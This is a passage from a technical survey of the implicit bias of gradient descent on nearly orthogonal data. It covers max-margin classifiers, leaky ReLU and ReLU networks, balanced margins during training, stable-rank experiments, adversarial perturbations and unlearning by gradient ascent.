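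Outliers can destroy this uniformity however large d is. Suppose one class contains m outliers whose squared distance from the midpoint between the class centres, noise included, is D. If m exceeds 4D/Δ, where Δ is the squared distance between the centres, the limiting weight of every ordinary point in that class is zero. With a single outlier, this happens when the outlier is closer to the midpoint than its class centre is. These weights vanish only if the signal is about as strong as the noise, so the data are not nearly orthogonal.

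### The ℓ1 version

Ardeshir and colleagues also asked what happens if the classifier minimises the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, instead of the length of w. They conjectured that proliferation sets in only at a dimension that grows faster than n log n, and perhaps exponentially in n. In simulations with 10 to 70 points and up to 1,000 dimensions, the ℓ1 version needed more dimensions than the ordinary one, and the transition was less sharp. Such small samples can't distinguish exponential growth from, say, quadratic growth.

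The argument for exponential growth is geometric. The multipliers of the ℓ1 problem lie at a corner of a random polytope in n dimensions, defined by d pairs of parallel faces. When d is exponential in n, the polytope is almost round, and the ℓ1 problem should behave like the ordinary one.

Ardeshir and colleagues also stated a theorem that ℓ1 proliferation almost never happens if d is below about 1.29n. They argue that a given corner has all its coordinates positive with probability 2^(−n), and that the number of corners is at most the number of ways to choose n features out of d. That count is too small, because when d = n there is only one way to choose the features, but the polytope is a skewed cube with 2^n corners. So even this modest bound needs a different proof. The surveys of later work by Hsu and colleagues in 2022 and by Kaushik and colleagues in 2023 cover mixtures, several classes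 and kernels, but report no progress on the ℓ1 conjecture.

### Proliferation and test error

Every training point can be a support vector whether the test error is low or high. Muthukumar and colleagues studied Gaussian inputs with a few strong directions, one of which determines the correct label. In one version, d = n^(3/2), √n of the directions have variance of about n^(1−q), and the rest have variance close to 1, so a larger q means a weaker signal. Hsu and colleagues' theorem implies that, for large n, every point is a support vector when q is between ½ and 1. But the error, measured against the correct labels, tends to zero only if q is below ¾.

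A rough calculation explains the ¾. With nearly equal weights, the signal contributes about n · n^(1−q)/d = n^(½−q) to the output at a new point, and the noise from the n training points contributes about √(n/d) = n^(−¼). The signal is larger exactly when q is below ¾. The weights become nearly equal as n grows on both sides of ¾, because d₂ is of order n^(3/2), far above n log n. In this model, then, the strength of the signal determines whether the classifier generalises.

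## Leaky ReLU networks at the end of training

The near-orthogonality argument also works for a simple neural network whose output is not a linear function of its input. The network has m hidden units, or neurons, and computes

f(x; W) = Σ a_j φ(⟨w_j, x⟩), with φ(z) = max(γz, z).

The leaky ReLU φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope γ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the neurons' weight vectors w_j, which are the rows of the matrix W. The output weights a_j stay fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m, and a neuron is called positive or negative according to the sign of its output weight.

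The network is homogeneous with L = 1, so once the loss is low enough, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of the max-margin problem. Frei and colleagues (2022) proved that on p-orthogonal data with p ≥ 3/γ³, the loss gets low enough for any network width and initialization. They also worked out the form of the KKT point.

### Two weight vectors

Under the same condition on p, every training point has a positive multiplier and a margin of exactly 1. All the positive neurons have the same weight vector v, and all the negative neurons have the same weight vector u, where

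√m v = Σ₊ λ_i x_i − γ Σ₋ λ_i x_i

√m u = Σ₋ λ_i x_i − γ Σ₊ λ_i x_i.

Σ₊ runs over the training points labeled +1 and Σ₋ over those labeled −1. W therefore has rank at most two, even if the network has thousands of neurons. The vector v has a positive inner product with every positive training point and a negative one with every negative point, and the signs are reversed for u.

Only one such KKT point exists, and it is the global optimum of the margin problem. This is a much stronger result than the general theory guarantees. In the earlier ReLU example, one neuron never moved, and the KKT point was not even a local optimum. A leaky ReLU always has a slope of at least γ, so no neuron can get stuck this way.

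### Why the signs are forced

For a positive neuron, the KKT conditions say that

√m w_j = Σ λ_i y_i σ_ij x_i,

where σ_ij is the slope of φ at ⟨w_j, x_i⟩. The slope is 1 if that inner product is positive and γ if it is negative. (At zero it can be anything in between.) The equation is circular, since the weights depend on the slopes and the slopes depend on the weights. In principle it could have many solutions, with different neurons active on different points.

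Frei and colleagues got around this by first bounding the multipliers without knowing the slopes. Let g_i be λ_i times the average slope at point i over all the neurons, and take the point with the largest g_i. As before, ζ is the largest absolute inner product between two different points. The point's own contribution to its margin is at least γ g_i R_min², and the interference from the other points is at most n g_i ζ. The margin must equal 1, because the multiplier is positive. This gives

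g_i < 3/(2γR_min²), and hence λ_i < 3/(2γ²R_min²),

since the average slope is at least γ. The lower bound, λ_i > 1/(2R_max²), follows as in the linear case.

These bounds are enough to determine the signs. Consider points of length 1 with γ = 0.5 and p = 24, the smallest p that the theorem allows for this slope. The multipliers lie between 0.5 and 6. In the inner product of √m w_j with x_i, the term from x_i itself has the sign of y_i and an absolute value above 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if the slope is only γ. The other terms add up to less than 6nζ in absolute value. Since nζ is at most 1/24, their sum is below 0.25 and can't reverse the sign. The γ³ in the condition comes from the same comparison, with one factor of γ from the smallest possible slope and two from the upper bound on the multipliers.

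So every positive neuron has slope 1 on the positive points and slope γ on the negative points, and every negative neuron has the reverse. With these slopes, the equation for w_j is the same for all neurons of one sign, so they share a weight vector. The constraints are then also linear in v and u, so the remaining problem is convex and has a single solution. Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson had earlier derived a linear boundary by assuming that neurons of the same sign eventually agree on every training point. It was unclear when that assumption would hold, and near-orthogonality of the training points is one condition under which it does.

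The argument fails for the ordinary ReLU, where γ = 0. A point then contributes nothing to the weights of a neuron that is inactive on it, so nothing forces the sign. Frei and colleagues conjectured that the boundary may not be linear in this case.

### A linear boundary from a nonlinear network

Suppose the network has m₊ positive and m₋ negative neurons. For a new input x, let A = (m₊/√m)⟨v, x⟩ and B = −(m₋/√m)⟨u, x⟩. Without the nonlinearity, the output would be A + B = ⟨z, x⟩, where z = (m₊v − m₋u)/√m. The leaky ReLU multiplies each of A and B by 1 or γ.

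If A and B have the same sign, these multiplications can't change the sign of the sum. If they have opposite signs, then ⟨v, x⟩ and ⟨u, x⟩ have the same sign, so A and B are multiplied by the same number and the sign of the sum still doesn't change. The network therefore classifies every input as the linear classifier z does. Its output is still not linear, since its size can be anywhere between γ|⟨z, x⟩| and |⟨z, x⟩|.

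The network has the largest possible normalised margin among networks of its kind, but z need not be the max-margin linear classifier. Frei and colleagues showed that z gives every training point a margin of at least 1 and that z is at most 2/(κ + γ) times as long as the max-margin classifier, where κ is the square root of the ratio of the smaller neuron count to the larger. With equal counts and γ = 0.5, the factor is 1.33.

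### How equal the weights are

The formulas for v and u make z a weighted sum of the y_i x_i with positive weights. If half the neurons are positive, the weight of point i is (1 + γ)λ_i/2. In their 2023 paper, Frei and colleagues proved that in this case z is τ-uniform with

τ = (R²/γ²)(1 + 2/(γpR² − 2)),

again assuming p ≥ 3/γ³. For points of equal length with γ = 0.5 and p = 24, this is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. The linear max-margin classifier on the same data has τ = 1.09. As p grows, the network's τ tends to 1/γ² for points of equal length, which suggests that leakiness makes the weights unequal even on perfectly orthogonal data. The difference has consequences, because the share of wrong labels that the 2023 theorems allow for these networks shrinks in proportion to γ².

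However, the true weights are much closer to equal than this. Neither paper says so, but it follows from their equations. Substituting v and u into the output gives the margin of point i as

½[(1 + γ²)λ_i‖x_i‖² + (1 + γ²) Σ_same λ_k⟨x_i, x_k⟩ − 2γ Σ_other λ_k⟨x_i, x_k⟩],

where the first sum runs over the other points with the same label and the second over the points with the opposite label. The formula is the same for positive and negative points. Dividing by (1 + γ²)/2 turns it into the margin formula for a linear classifier, except that the last sum now has the factor 2γ/(1 + γ²). This factor is never above 1, because 1 + γ² − 2γ = (1 − γ)². So the interference obeys the same bound as in the linear case.

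All the margins equal 1 by the structure theorem, so the linear proof applies unchanged. When the neuron counts are equal, the weights in z therefore satisfy the same bound as those of the linear max-margin classifier, and τ tends to R² as p grows, for any γ.

The factor 1/γ² arises because the 2023 proof allows every neuron to have slope γ at a training point. A neuron's slope at a point affects that point's own contribution through both the neuron's weights and its output, so the contribution is λ_i‖x_i‖² times the average squared slope. Once the signs are known, half the neurons have slope 1 at any given training point, so the average squared slope is (1 + γ²)/2, which is at least 1/2.

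The next table compares the two bounds for points of equal length, using the smallest p that the theorem allows.

| γ | Smallest p | τ in the 2023 proposition | τ from the linear argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 4.8 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 101 | 1.0007 |

An example in the 2022 paper agrees with this. It has γ = ½, equal neuron counts and three unit vectors as data points: (−1, 0, 0) with label −1, and (ε, √(1 − ε²), 0) and (0, 0, 1) with label +1. The first two multipliers are 8/(5 + 4ε) and the third is 8/5. The largest ε that the theorem allows is 1/72, which corresponds to p = 24. At this ε, the largest multiplier is 1.011 times the smallest, while the proposition guarantees only that this ratio is at most 4.8.

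The result is similar for the ten points with equal inner products, eight positive and two negative. At p = 24, a minority point has 1.045 times the weight of a majority point in the network, compared with 1.049 in the linear classifier. The network's weights are slightly more even because points with opposite labels affect each other less.

For Gaussian inputs, the required dimension grows like p², so the requirement p ≥ 3/γ³ makes it grow like 1/γ⁶. By the earlier estimate, a hundred points need about 1.7 million dimensions in the linear case, but about 106 million with γ = 0.5. Part of this increase may also come from the method of proof. For points of equal length and equal neuron counts, the signs of the two-vector solution are consistent whenever p > 2 + 1/γ, which is 4 for γ = 0.5 and 12 for γ = 0.1. Above that value, a KKT point with nearly uniform weights exists. For p between 2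 + 1/γ and 3/γ³, it has not been proved that there are no other KKT points to which gradient flow could converge instead.

### Unequal numbers of positive and negative neurons

The 2023 proposition assumes equal neuron counts, but the structure theorem allows any split with at least one neuron of each sign. Let q₊ and q₋ be the shares of positive and negative neurons. At a positive training point, a share q₊ of the neurons has slope 1 and the rest have slope γ, so the average slope is q₊ + γq₋ and the average squared slope is q₊ + γ²q₋. If the points are exactly orthogonal and of equal length, the multiplier is inversely proportional to the average squared slope. The weight in z is the multiplier times the average slope. Positive and negative points thus get weights proportional to

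(q₊ + γq₋)/(q₊ + γ²q₋) and (q₋ + γq₊)/(q₋ + γ²q₊).

The two expressions are equal when there are equal numbers of positive and negative neurons. If 90 per cent of the neurons are positive and γ = 0.5, they are 1.03 and 1.69, so each negative point has about 1.65 times the weight of each positive point.

*Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent* (Hashimoto, 2025) proves that gradient descent with finite steps also leads to two weight vectors and a linear boundary, and it derives the same two average squared slopes in another way. Once all the signs are fixed, the network is a linear classifier on extended inputs, each made of m copies of x_i, one per neuron, multiplied by that neuron's output weight and slope. The squared length of an extended input is ‖x_i‖² times the average squared slope. If few neurons are negative, the negative points have shorter extended inputs,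 and they need larger multipliers for the same reason that short points do in an ordinary linear classifier.

| Share of positive neurons | Multiplier ratio, γ = 0.5 | Weight ratio, γ = 0.5 | Weight ratio, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 0.99 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 5.47 |
| limit as the share tends to 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Each ratio divides a negative point's value by a positive point's. In the limit, the multipliers differ by a factor of 1/γ², so the 2022 bounds on the multipliers, which cover every split, have the correct dependence on γ. But the weights in z never differ by more than a factor of 1/γ when the points are orthogonal and equally long, because the points with large multipliers have small average slopes.

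In a wide network whose output signs are chosen at random, with both signs equally likely, about half the neurons are positive. With 512 neurons, the share of positive neurons is within 0.044 of one half about 95 per cent of the time, and at the edge of that range the weight ratio for γ = 0.5 is only 1.05. A very narrow network can be less balanced. With eight positive and two negative neurons, the ratio is 1.42.

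With a ratio of 1.65 and equally many points in each class, z has about 73 per cent of the largest possible normalised margin. The general bound of Frei and colleagues guarantees 42 per cent. The effect on new data should be smaller. In the earlier model where each input is a signal yμ plus independent noise, the signal in z grows with the sum of the weights, and the noise grows with the square root of the sum of their squares. The unequal weights therefore lower the signal-to-noise ratio by as much as discarding about 6 per cent of the training points would.

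### Measured rank and test accuracy

The structure theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training, so Frei and colleagues (2022) also ran experiments with ordinary gradient descent. They tracked the stable rank of W, which is the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The stable rank never exceeds the rank, and directions in which W is small add little to it. For orthogonal points of equal length, balanced classes, equal neuron counts and γ = 0.1, the formulas for v and u give the limiting network a stable rank of about 1.7.

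One set of experiments used 100 points from two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with 15 per cent of the labels flipped. The network had 512 neurons, half of them positive, and a smoothed leaky ReLU with γ = 0.1. The stable rank fell faster in higher dimensions and with smaller initial weights. Initial weight size seemed to matter more than training length. With a large learning rate of 0.32, most of the fall came in the first step, while at 0.01 longer training lowered the rank further for most initial sizes.

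These data fall far short of the theorem's requirements. In 10,000 dimensions, one of the settings tested, p is about 0.2 by the Gaussian estimate, while the structure theorem requires 3,000 for γ = 0.1. So the tendency towards low rank is much more general than the proof. But the experiments didn't measure the weights of individual training points, and low rank doesn't by itself make those weights similar.

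Test accuracy also did not depend on how quickly the stable rank fell. Frei and colleagues compared TensorFlow's default initial weights with weights 50 times smaller. The stable rank fell much faster with the smaller weights, but in both cases the network eventually fitted all the training labels and reached 85 per cent accuracy on new data, the best possible when 15 per cent of the labels are wrong.

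They found something similar on CIFAR-10, using a 512-neuron ReLU network with bias terms and a trained second layer. Over a million steps, the stable rank never went below 74.0 with the default initialisation, but it fell to 3.25 with a smaller one. Training accuracy was nearly the same in both runs, and so was test accuracy. The theorem covers neither this architecture nor these data, but the result is a reason to be cautious about attributing good generalisation to low rank. In the run with small initial weights, the rank began to rise again only when a gap appeared between training and test accuracy.

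### A linear boundary without uniform weights

A linear boundary can also arise without near-orthogonality. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), Lyu, Li and colleagues studied leaky ReLU networks in which both layers are trained. Their data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every training point x, the set also contains −x with the opposite label. Such data are never nearly orthogonal, since x and −x point in opposite directions, and p can be at most 1/n.

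On symmetric data, the network with the largest normalised margin computes ((1 + γ)/4)⟨w*, x⟩, where w* is the max-margin linear classifier scaled to length 1. The network's output is linear, as well as its decision boundary, because one can replace each neuron with a suitably rescaled pair that has opposite weights in both layers, without reducing the normalised margin. The two leaky ReLUs in each pair then combine into a linear function, since φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + γ)z.

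Gradient flow reaches this solution with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) if the initial weights are small enough. For ten neurons, that is 99.8 per cent. Lyu and colleagues needed this condition on the weights because symmetric data can have other KKT points, including some with nonlinear boundaries. On nearly orthogonal data there is only one KKT point, so the initial weights don't matter.

The weights of the training points can be very unequal in the symmetric case. One such case consists of the five points in the plane from the first example of a max-margin classifier, plus the mirror image of each with the opposite label. A mirror image imposes the same constraint on a linear classifier as the original, so the max-margin classifier is still (1, 0), and only two of the five pairs determine it.

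Early in training, though, the neurons line up with a uniform classifier. Lyu and colleagues showed that from small initial weights, each neuron first turns towards the unweighted average of the y_i x_i or its opposite. In the example, the average points along (11, 1). The final direction (1, 0) emerges only later, when the points with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. On nearly orthogonal data with points of equal length, the early and late directions almost coincide.

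They also showed that margin maximisation is fragile without symmetry. To any linearly separable dataset, one can add three points such that gradient flow from small initial weights still ends, with high probability, at a linear boundary, even though a nonlinear boundary would give a larger margin. All three points have label +1. One lies far out along w*, and the other two lie far out on either side of it, just on the positive side of the hyperplane perpendicular to w*.

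### When the correct boundary is not linear

On some distributions, a linear boundary can do no better than chance. Frei and colleagues' 2022 paper considers four Gaussian clouds centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. Points near ±μ₁ have label +1 and points near ±μ₂ have label −1. Every linear classifier through the origin has an error of one half on this distribution, because x and −x are equally likely and have the same label, but the classifier gives them opposite predictions.

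A leaky ReLU network with enough neurons can represent a good classifier for these data. But if the dimension is high enough for the training points to be nearly orthogonal, gradient flow from any initialization converges to a network with a linear boundary and a test error of 50 per cent. With equal neuron counts, the weights s_i in the sum Σ s_i y_i x_i are nearly uniform, so the training points near μ₁ largely cancel those near −μ₁, and likewise for μ₂ and −μ₂. The sum is then mostly the noise of the individual points, which is enough to fit the training labels but doesn't help classify new points.

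Uniform weights still give an error of one half here, even though the label is a fixed function of the input and not unpredictable as in the coin-toss example. High dimension doesn't fully explain the error either, since Frei and colleagues cite earlier work in which ReLU networks generalised well on high-dimensional data of this kind when training stopped early.

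## How gradient descent balances the training points

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier so slowly that no real training run comes close to the limit, but the training points can get similar weights much earlier. If a linear classifier starts at w = 0, every margin is zero, so the logistic loss has the same derivative at every training point. The first step therefore moves w to a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, which is τ-uniform with τ = 1 for any data, orthogonal or not.

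In every later step, points with smaller margins gain more weight because their loss derivatives are larger. A point with margin 3 gains about seven times as much weight as one with margin 5. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular, each point's added weight mostly increases its own margin, so the smaller margins catch up with the larger ones.

### Margins that grow like log t

For exactly perpendicular points and the exponential loss, the margin of each point follows its own recursion,

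m(t+1) − m(t) = c · e^(−m(t)),

where c is the step size times the squared length of the point. Taking exponentials gives

e^(m(t+1)) = e^(m(t)) · exp(c · e^(−m(t))) ≈ e^(m(t)) + c,

because exp(u) is close to 1 + u for small u. So e^m grows by about c at every step, and

m(t) ≈ log(e^(m(0)) + ct).

For margins that start at zero or above, the true value is never below this and never more than c above it.

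A difference in starting margins soon disappears. With c = 0.1, if one point starts at margin 5 and another at 0, their margins after 10,000 steps are about 7.05 and 6.91. A difference in c has a more lasting effect, since the gap between the two margins tends to the log of the ratio of their c values. But the margins keep growing, so the gap shrinks as a share of the margin, like 1/log t.

The next table shows gradient flow from w = 0 on two perpendicular training points of lengths 1 and 2. Training time T is the step size times the number of steps.

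| T | Margin of short point | Margin of long point | Gap | Weight of short point ÷ weight of long point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 5.99 | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 10.60 | 1.39 | 3.48 |
| 100 million | 18.42 | 19.81 | 1.39 | 3.72 |

The weights start out equal and drift towards a ratio of 4, which is R², while the margins start at a ratio of 1 to 4 and drift towards equality. Gradient descent thus balances the margins, and the weights end up equal only if the points have equal length. The drift is so slow that T would have to reach about 10^60 to bring the weight ratio within 1 per cent of 4. On perpendicular points of unequal length, a classifier after any realistic amount of training is therefore more uniform than the max-margin classifier.

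When the points are not perpendicular, those with more interference from the others have smaller margins at first, and gradient descent then increases their weights faster. In the example of ten points with equal inner products and p = 3, a minority point has only 66 per cent of the margin of a majority point after the first step. The ratio of its weight to that of a majority point then rises towards 1.36.

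If every point is a support vector, the final gap between two margins is the logarithm of the ratio of their multipliers. Late in training, the weight of point i grows like λ_i log T, so its rate of increase is λ_i/T. With the exponential loss, that rate is also e^(−m_i), which gives m_i ≈ log T − log λ_i. In the ten-point example, the gap is log 1.36, or 0.31. If the max-margin classifier has τ = 3, no two margins end up more than about 1.1 apart.

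### The same balance in a two-layer network

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) extended this argument to networks trained with the logistic loss and finite steps. The network has m positive neurons with output weights fixed at 1/m and m negative neurons with output weights fixed at −1/m. The initial weights are small and drawn from a Gaussian. In the notation used so far, the theorems require p > C/γ⁴ for the leaky ReLU and p > C for the ReLU, where C is a large, unspecified constant.

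The analysis starts by writing each neuron's weight vector as its initial value plus a sum over the training points:

w_r(t) = w_r(0) + Σ h_ri(t) x_i/‖x_i‖².

The coefficient h_ri is roughly the amount by which training has changed the neuron's inner product with x_i. At every step it changes in proportion to the squared length of x_i, the size of the loss derivative at x_i, and the slope of the activation at ⟨w_r, x_i⟩. It increases if the neuron's output sign matches the label of x_i and decreases otherwise, so it never changes direction.

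Applying the recursion to these coefficients risks circular reasoning. A point's margin follows the recursion only if interference from the other points is small, and the interference is small only if no other point has much larger coefficients. Two "automatic balance" lemmas resolve this by induction on time. While the margins are small, all the loss derivatives are similar in size, so the coefficients grow at similar rates. Later, if the coefficients have been balanced up to some step, each margin depends mainly on the point's own coefficients and grows logarithmically, so the coefficients remain balanced at the next step.

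In the leaky ReLU lemma, each point's coefficients are summed in absolute value over all neurons, and any point's sum is at least cγ² times any other point's, where c is a constant. The ReLU lemma concerns the neurons that have the same sign as a point's label and respond to the point at the start of training. The point's coefficient in each of these neurons is at least a constant times the absolute value of any other coefficient in the network.

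These guarantees are loose. The constant in the leaky ReLU proof is at most 1/6, so with γ = 0.5 the lemma allows one point to have 24 times the total of another. In the ReLU proof, the constant is below 1/14. The lemmas help control the interference, but they don't show that the weights are nearly equal.

The result for margins is sharper. At each step, a point's margin rises by its squared length times its loss derivative, multiplied by a number between 1/5 and 3, up to a factor common to all points. Suppose point k has a larger margin than point i. If the derivative at i is at least 15R² times the derivative at k, then i gains at least as much as k, and the gap between their margins can't widen. If the ratio is smaller, the gap is below log(60R²), and one more step adds at most 1. For points of equal length, no two margins differ by more than about 5.1.

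Since the size of the weights grows like log t, all the normalised margins become equal in the limit. The training loss falls like 1/t, as the recursion suggests. Frei and colleagues had proved only an upper bound of order 1/√t on the loss, for a smoothed leaky ReLU. But the guarantee on margins is weak for training runs of ordinary length. The margin has to reach 51 before a gap of 5.1 is only 10 per cent of it, and that takes on the order of 10²² steps even if c is about 1. Actual gaps can be much smaller, as in the ten-point example.

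With the leaky ReLU, the signs of the neurons' responses to the training points soon settle into the pattern of the two-vector solution described earlier. From then on, all positive neurons receive identical updates, and so do all negative neurons. Within each group, the differences between neurons stay constant while their lengths grow like log t, so their directions converge. The stable rank of each group therefore tends to 1, with an error of order 1/log t.

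If the network also converges in direction, its limit is a KKT point and therefore the two-vector solution. With equal neuron counts, that solution has nearly uniform weights. Kou and colleagues had to assume convergence in direction because Ji and Telgarsky's theorem covers only gradient flow.

### What changes with ReLU

With ReLU, a point has no effect on the neurons that are inactive on it. For exactly perpendicular inputs, Kou and colleagues worked out what happens to each pair of a neuron and a training point:

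| Neuron's output sign | Response to the point at the start | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the label | Active | Stays active; coefficient grows like log t |
| Same as the label | Inactive | Stays inactive; coefficient stays at zero |
| Opposite to the label | Active | Soon becomes inactive; coefficient stops changing |
| Opposite to the label | Inactive | Stays inactive; coefficient stays at zero |

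In the long run, a training point affects only the neurons of its own sign that were active on it at the start. Let K_i be the number of such neurons, out of m, for point i. The margin of point i is about 1/m times the sum of K_i equal coefficients. Every margin grows like log t, so each coefficient must grow like (m/K_i) log t. Even when the margins are equal, then, a point with a smaller K_i has a larger coefficient in each of its neurons.

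Random initialisation makes each neuron active on a given point with probability one half, and the points' weights become more equal as the network gets wider. For a hundred perpendicular points of equal length and m = 100, K_i typically ranges from about 37 to 63, so the largest weight is about 1.7 times the smallest. The ratio falls to about 1.17 for m = 1,000 and 1.05 for m = 10,000. With ten neurons of each sign, there is a 9 per cent chance that at least one of the hundred points has no active neuron of its own sign, and the network can never fit such a point. This is why the ReLU theorem requires a width of at least order log n and the leaky ReLU theorem does not.

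Even when the weights are equal, the decision boundary need not be linear. Let (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have label +1 and (0, 0, 1) have label −1, and let the network be very wide. A quarter of the positive neurons are then active on both positive points, a quarter on the first only, a quarter on the second only and a quarter on neither. At an input (a, b, 0), the output in the limit is proportional to

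max(a, 0) + max(b, 0) + max(a + b, 0).

The network assigns +1 to both (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). A linear classifier without an intercept would have to give these points opposite labels, because they are negatives of each other. Uniform weights therefore don't reduce a ReLU network to the average of the y_i x_i, although they do reduce a linear classifier to it.

The network also does not reach the largest possible margin. In a wide network trained on perpendicular points of length 1, with the margins rescaled to 1, each point ends up with a coefficient of 2 in half of the neurons of its sign. A coefficient of 1 in all of them would give the same margin with half the squared norm, so the network's normalised margin is about 71 per cent of the maximum.

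The same pattern explains the stable rank. Kou and colleagues proved that it stays below a constant for ReLU networks, and that for suitable perpendicular data it approaches about 2 for the neurons of each sign. Expressed in terms of the training points, the positive neurons' weight matrix is a random arrangement of zeros and twos, with an average entry of 1 and an average squared entry of 2. The largest stretching factor of such a large matrix depends almost entirely on the average entry, so the stable rank is about 2/1² = 2. It stays there no matter how equal the points' weights become, so stable rank does not measure balance.

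For inputs that are only nearly perpendicular, Kou and colleagues proved the result in the first row of the table, that a neuron with the right sign stays active on a point once it is active there. They left open whether other neurons might switch on and off forever. The initial responses matter less when inputs are strongly correlated. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) studies squared loss and inputs within 45 degrees of a common direction. Early in training, the set of points to which a neuron responds grows step by step if its output weight is positive and shrinks if that weight is negative.

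Balanced growth also depends on keeping the output weights fixed. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) trained both layers from very small initial weights, using squared loss. In one run with six neurons and 64 perpendicular points, the loss stayed almost flat for long periods between abrupt drops, and the network fitted another group of points at each drop. When both layers are trained, a neuron grows in proportion to its current size, so small differences in growth rate compound. The neuron with the strongest combined gradient from its points becomes large while the others are still close to zero. In the network of Kou and colleagues, a neuron's growth doesn't depend on its size, and all the points begin to gain margin at once. Training both layers with the logistic loss should produce a similar imbalance early on, before the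 points with small margins catch up, because that loss also has nearly constant derivatives while the margins are close to zero.

### Experiments with stable rank

Kou and colleagues tested their theorems on ten training points in 784 dimensions, drawn from two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. They used m = 100 and activation slopes from 0 (ReLU) to 1 (linear). Over 50 steps, the stable rank fell faster and further for larger slopes. Over 1,000 steps, it approached 1 for the larger slopes but not for ReLU. In a separate test with 20 perpendicular inputs in 40 dimensions and m = 10,000, the stable rank for ReLU approached 2, as predicted.

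The Gaussian data do not meet the near-orthogonality condition. The squared lengths are about 784 and the largest of the 45 inner products is typically about 70, so p is around 0.9, which is too low even for the proposition about linear classifiers. The ReLU proof needs a far larger p, because its constants require the smallest squared length to be at least 140n times the largest inner product. By the Gaussian estimate, that would take about 18 million dimensions. Low stable rank occurs well outside the range of the theorem, as it did in the earlier experiments of Frei and colleagues.

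These data also show that a low-rank network that fits its training points well may still classify new inputs poorly. The entries of μ have a variance of only 0.0001, so the length of μ is about 0.28, while the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. Even a classifier that used the exact μ would be right only 61 per cent of the time. The uniform classifier Σ y_i x_i built from ten training points would be right about 50.4 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, because the signal is too weak for equal weights to help.

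On MNIST, with width m = 1,000, the stable rank depended mostly on the size of the initial weights and the length of training. It dropped quickly when the initial weights were small enough. Kou and colleagues also varied the width from 10 to 1,000. The narrowest network had both a low stable rank and low test accuracy, because it was too small to fit the task. Beyond a certain width, neither stable rank nor test accuracy changed much.

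All these experiments report stable rank, and some also report training loss or test error. None tracks the margins or weights of individual points, so they don't test the central prediction about balance.

### Small changes that flip the prediction

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that flips the prediction at a training point has length equal to the point's normalised margin. For n points of length 1 with p ≥ 3, the max-margin classifier has a normalised margin of at most √(2/n), as shown earlier. With a hundred points, a change of length about 0.14 is enough to flip the prediction at at least one of them. No other linear classifier without an intercept does better at its most vulnerable training point, so the implicit bias does not cause this vulnerability.

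The training method can affect how easily a network is fooled. Suppose the data form k tight clusters whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1, with half the clusters labelled +1 and half −1. A rule that gives each input the label of the nearest centre tolerates any change to a centre shorter than about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. A wide ReLU network trained on the centres, with the balanced coefficients described above, also classifies new points near the centres correctly, but much smaller changes can fool it.

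To see this, take an input at a positive centre, subtract s times every positive centre, and add s times every negative centre. Each of these changes is tiny, but the network gives all the centres similar weight, so their effects add up. The positive neurons' contribution falls from 1 to 1 − s(k + 2)/4, and the negative neurons subtract a further sk/2. The output reaches zero at

s = 4/(3k + 2).

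The total change consists of k perpendicular parts, each of length s, so its length is s√k, which is 0.13 for a hundred clusters and 0.013 for ten thousand. The same change flips the prediction at every positive centre, and its reverse does so at every negative one. As k grows, accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high, but robustness to altered inputs falls roughly as 1/√k.

Earlier work also linked implicit bias to adversarial examples. Chistikov and colleagues cite Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, who used the theory of margin maximisation to study why trained networks are so susceptible to such examples.

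### Removing one training point

Because a KKT point is a weighted sum over the training data, one can also try to remove a single point's contribution. This is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to undo the effect of particular data without retraining from scratch, for example after a legal request for deletion. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) proved in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that on nearly orthogonal data, one step of gradient ascent, which increases the loss on the unwanted point, is enough.

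The linear classifier is a weighted sum of the training points, ŵ = Σ λ_i y_i x_i. A gradient ascent step on point r subtracts a multiple of y_r x_r. With the right step size, that multiple is λ_r, and only the weighted sum of the remaining points is left. Their margins change by at most λ_r times the largest absolute inner product between x_r and any of them. If this change is small, the new classifier nearly satisfies the KKT conditions for the remaining data.

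In the first three-point example, where the inputs are about 84 degrees apart, the classifier before unlearning is 34 degrees from the one that training without (10, 1, 0) would produce. Subtracting that point's term reduces the angle to 5 degrees. The remaining error comes from the other two weights, which had adjusted to the deleted point.

The same step works for a ReLU network because the gradient at point r has the same pattern across neurons as the point's term in the KKT conditions. Both are zero for neurons inactive on the point and proportional to the output weight for the others, so one step removes the term from every neuron. Uniform weights make the step size easier to choose, since in the linear case λ_r is close to 1/‖x_r‖² for every point.

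Melamed and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the new parameters point in nearly the same direction as an approximate KKT point for the remaining data. In the linear case the exact KKT point is unique, so the classifier is close to a retrained one. A ReLU network can have many KKT points, and retraining might lead to a different one, so the criterion is necessary but not sufficient for matching a retrained network. They also proved that, for data from a mixture of Gaussians, the network still generalises well after unlearning. One would expect this if every point contributes only a small and similar share to the classifier.

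## Other losses and other optimisers

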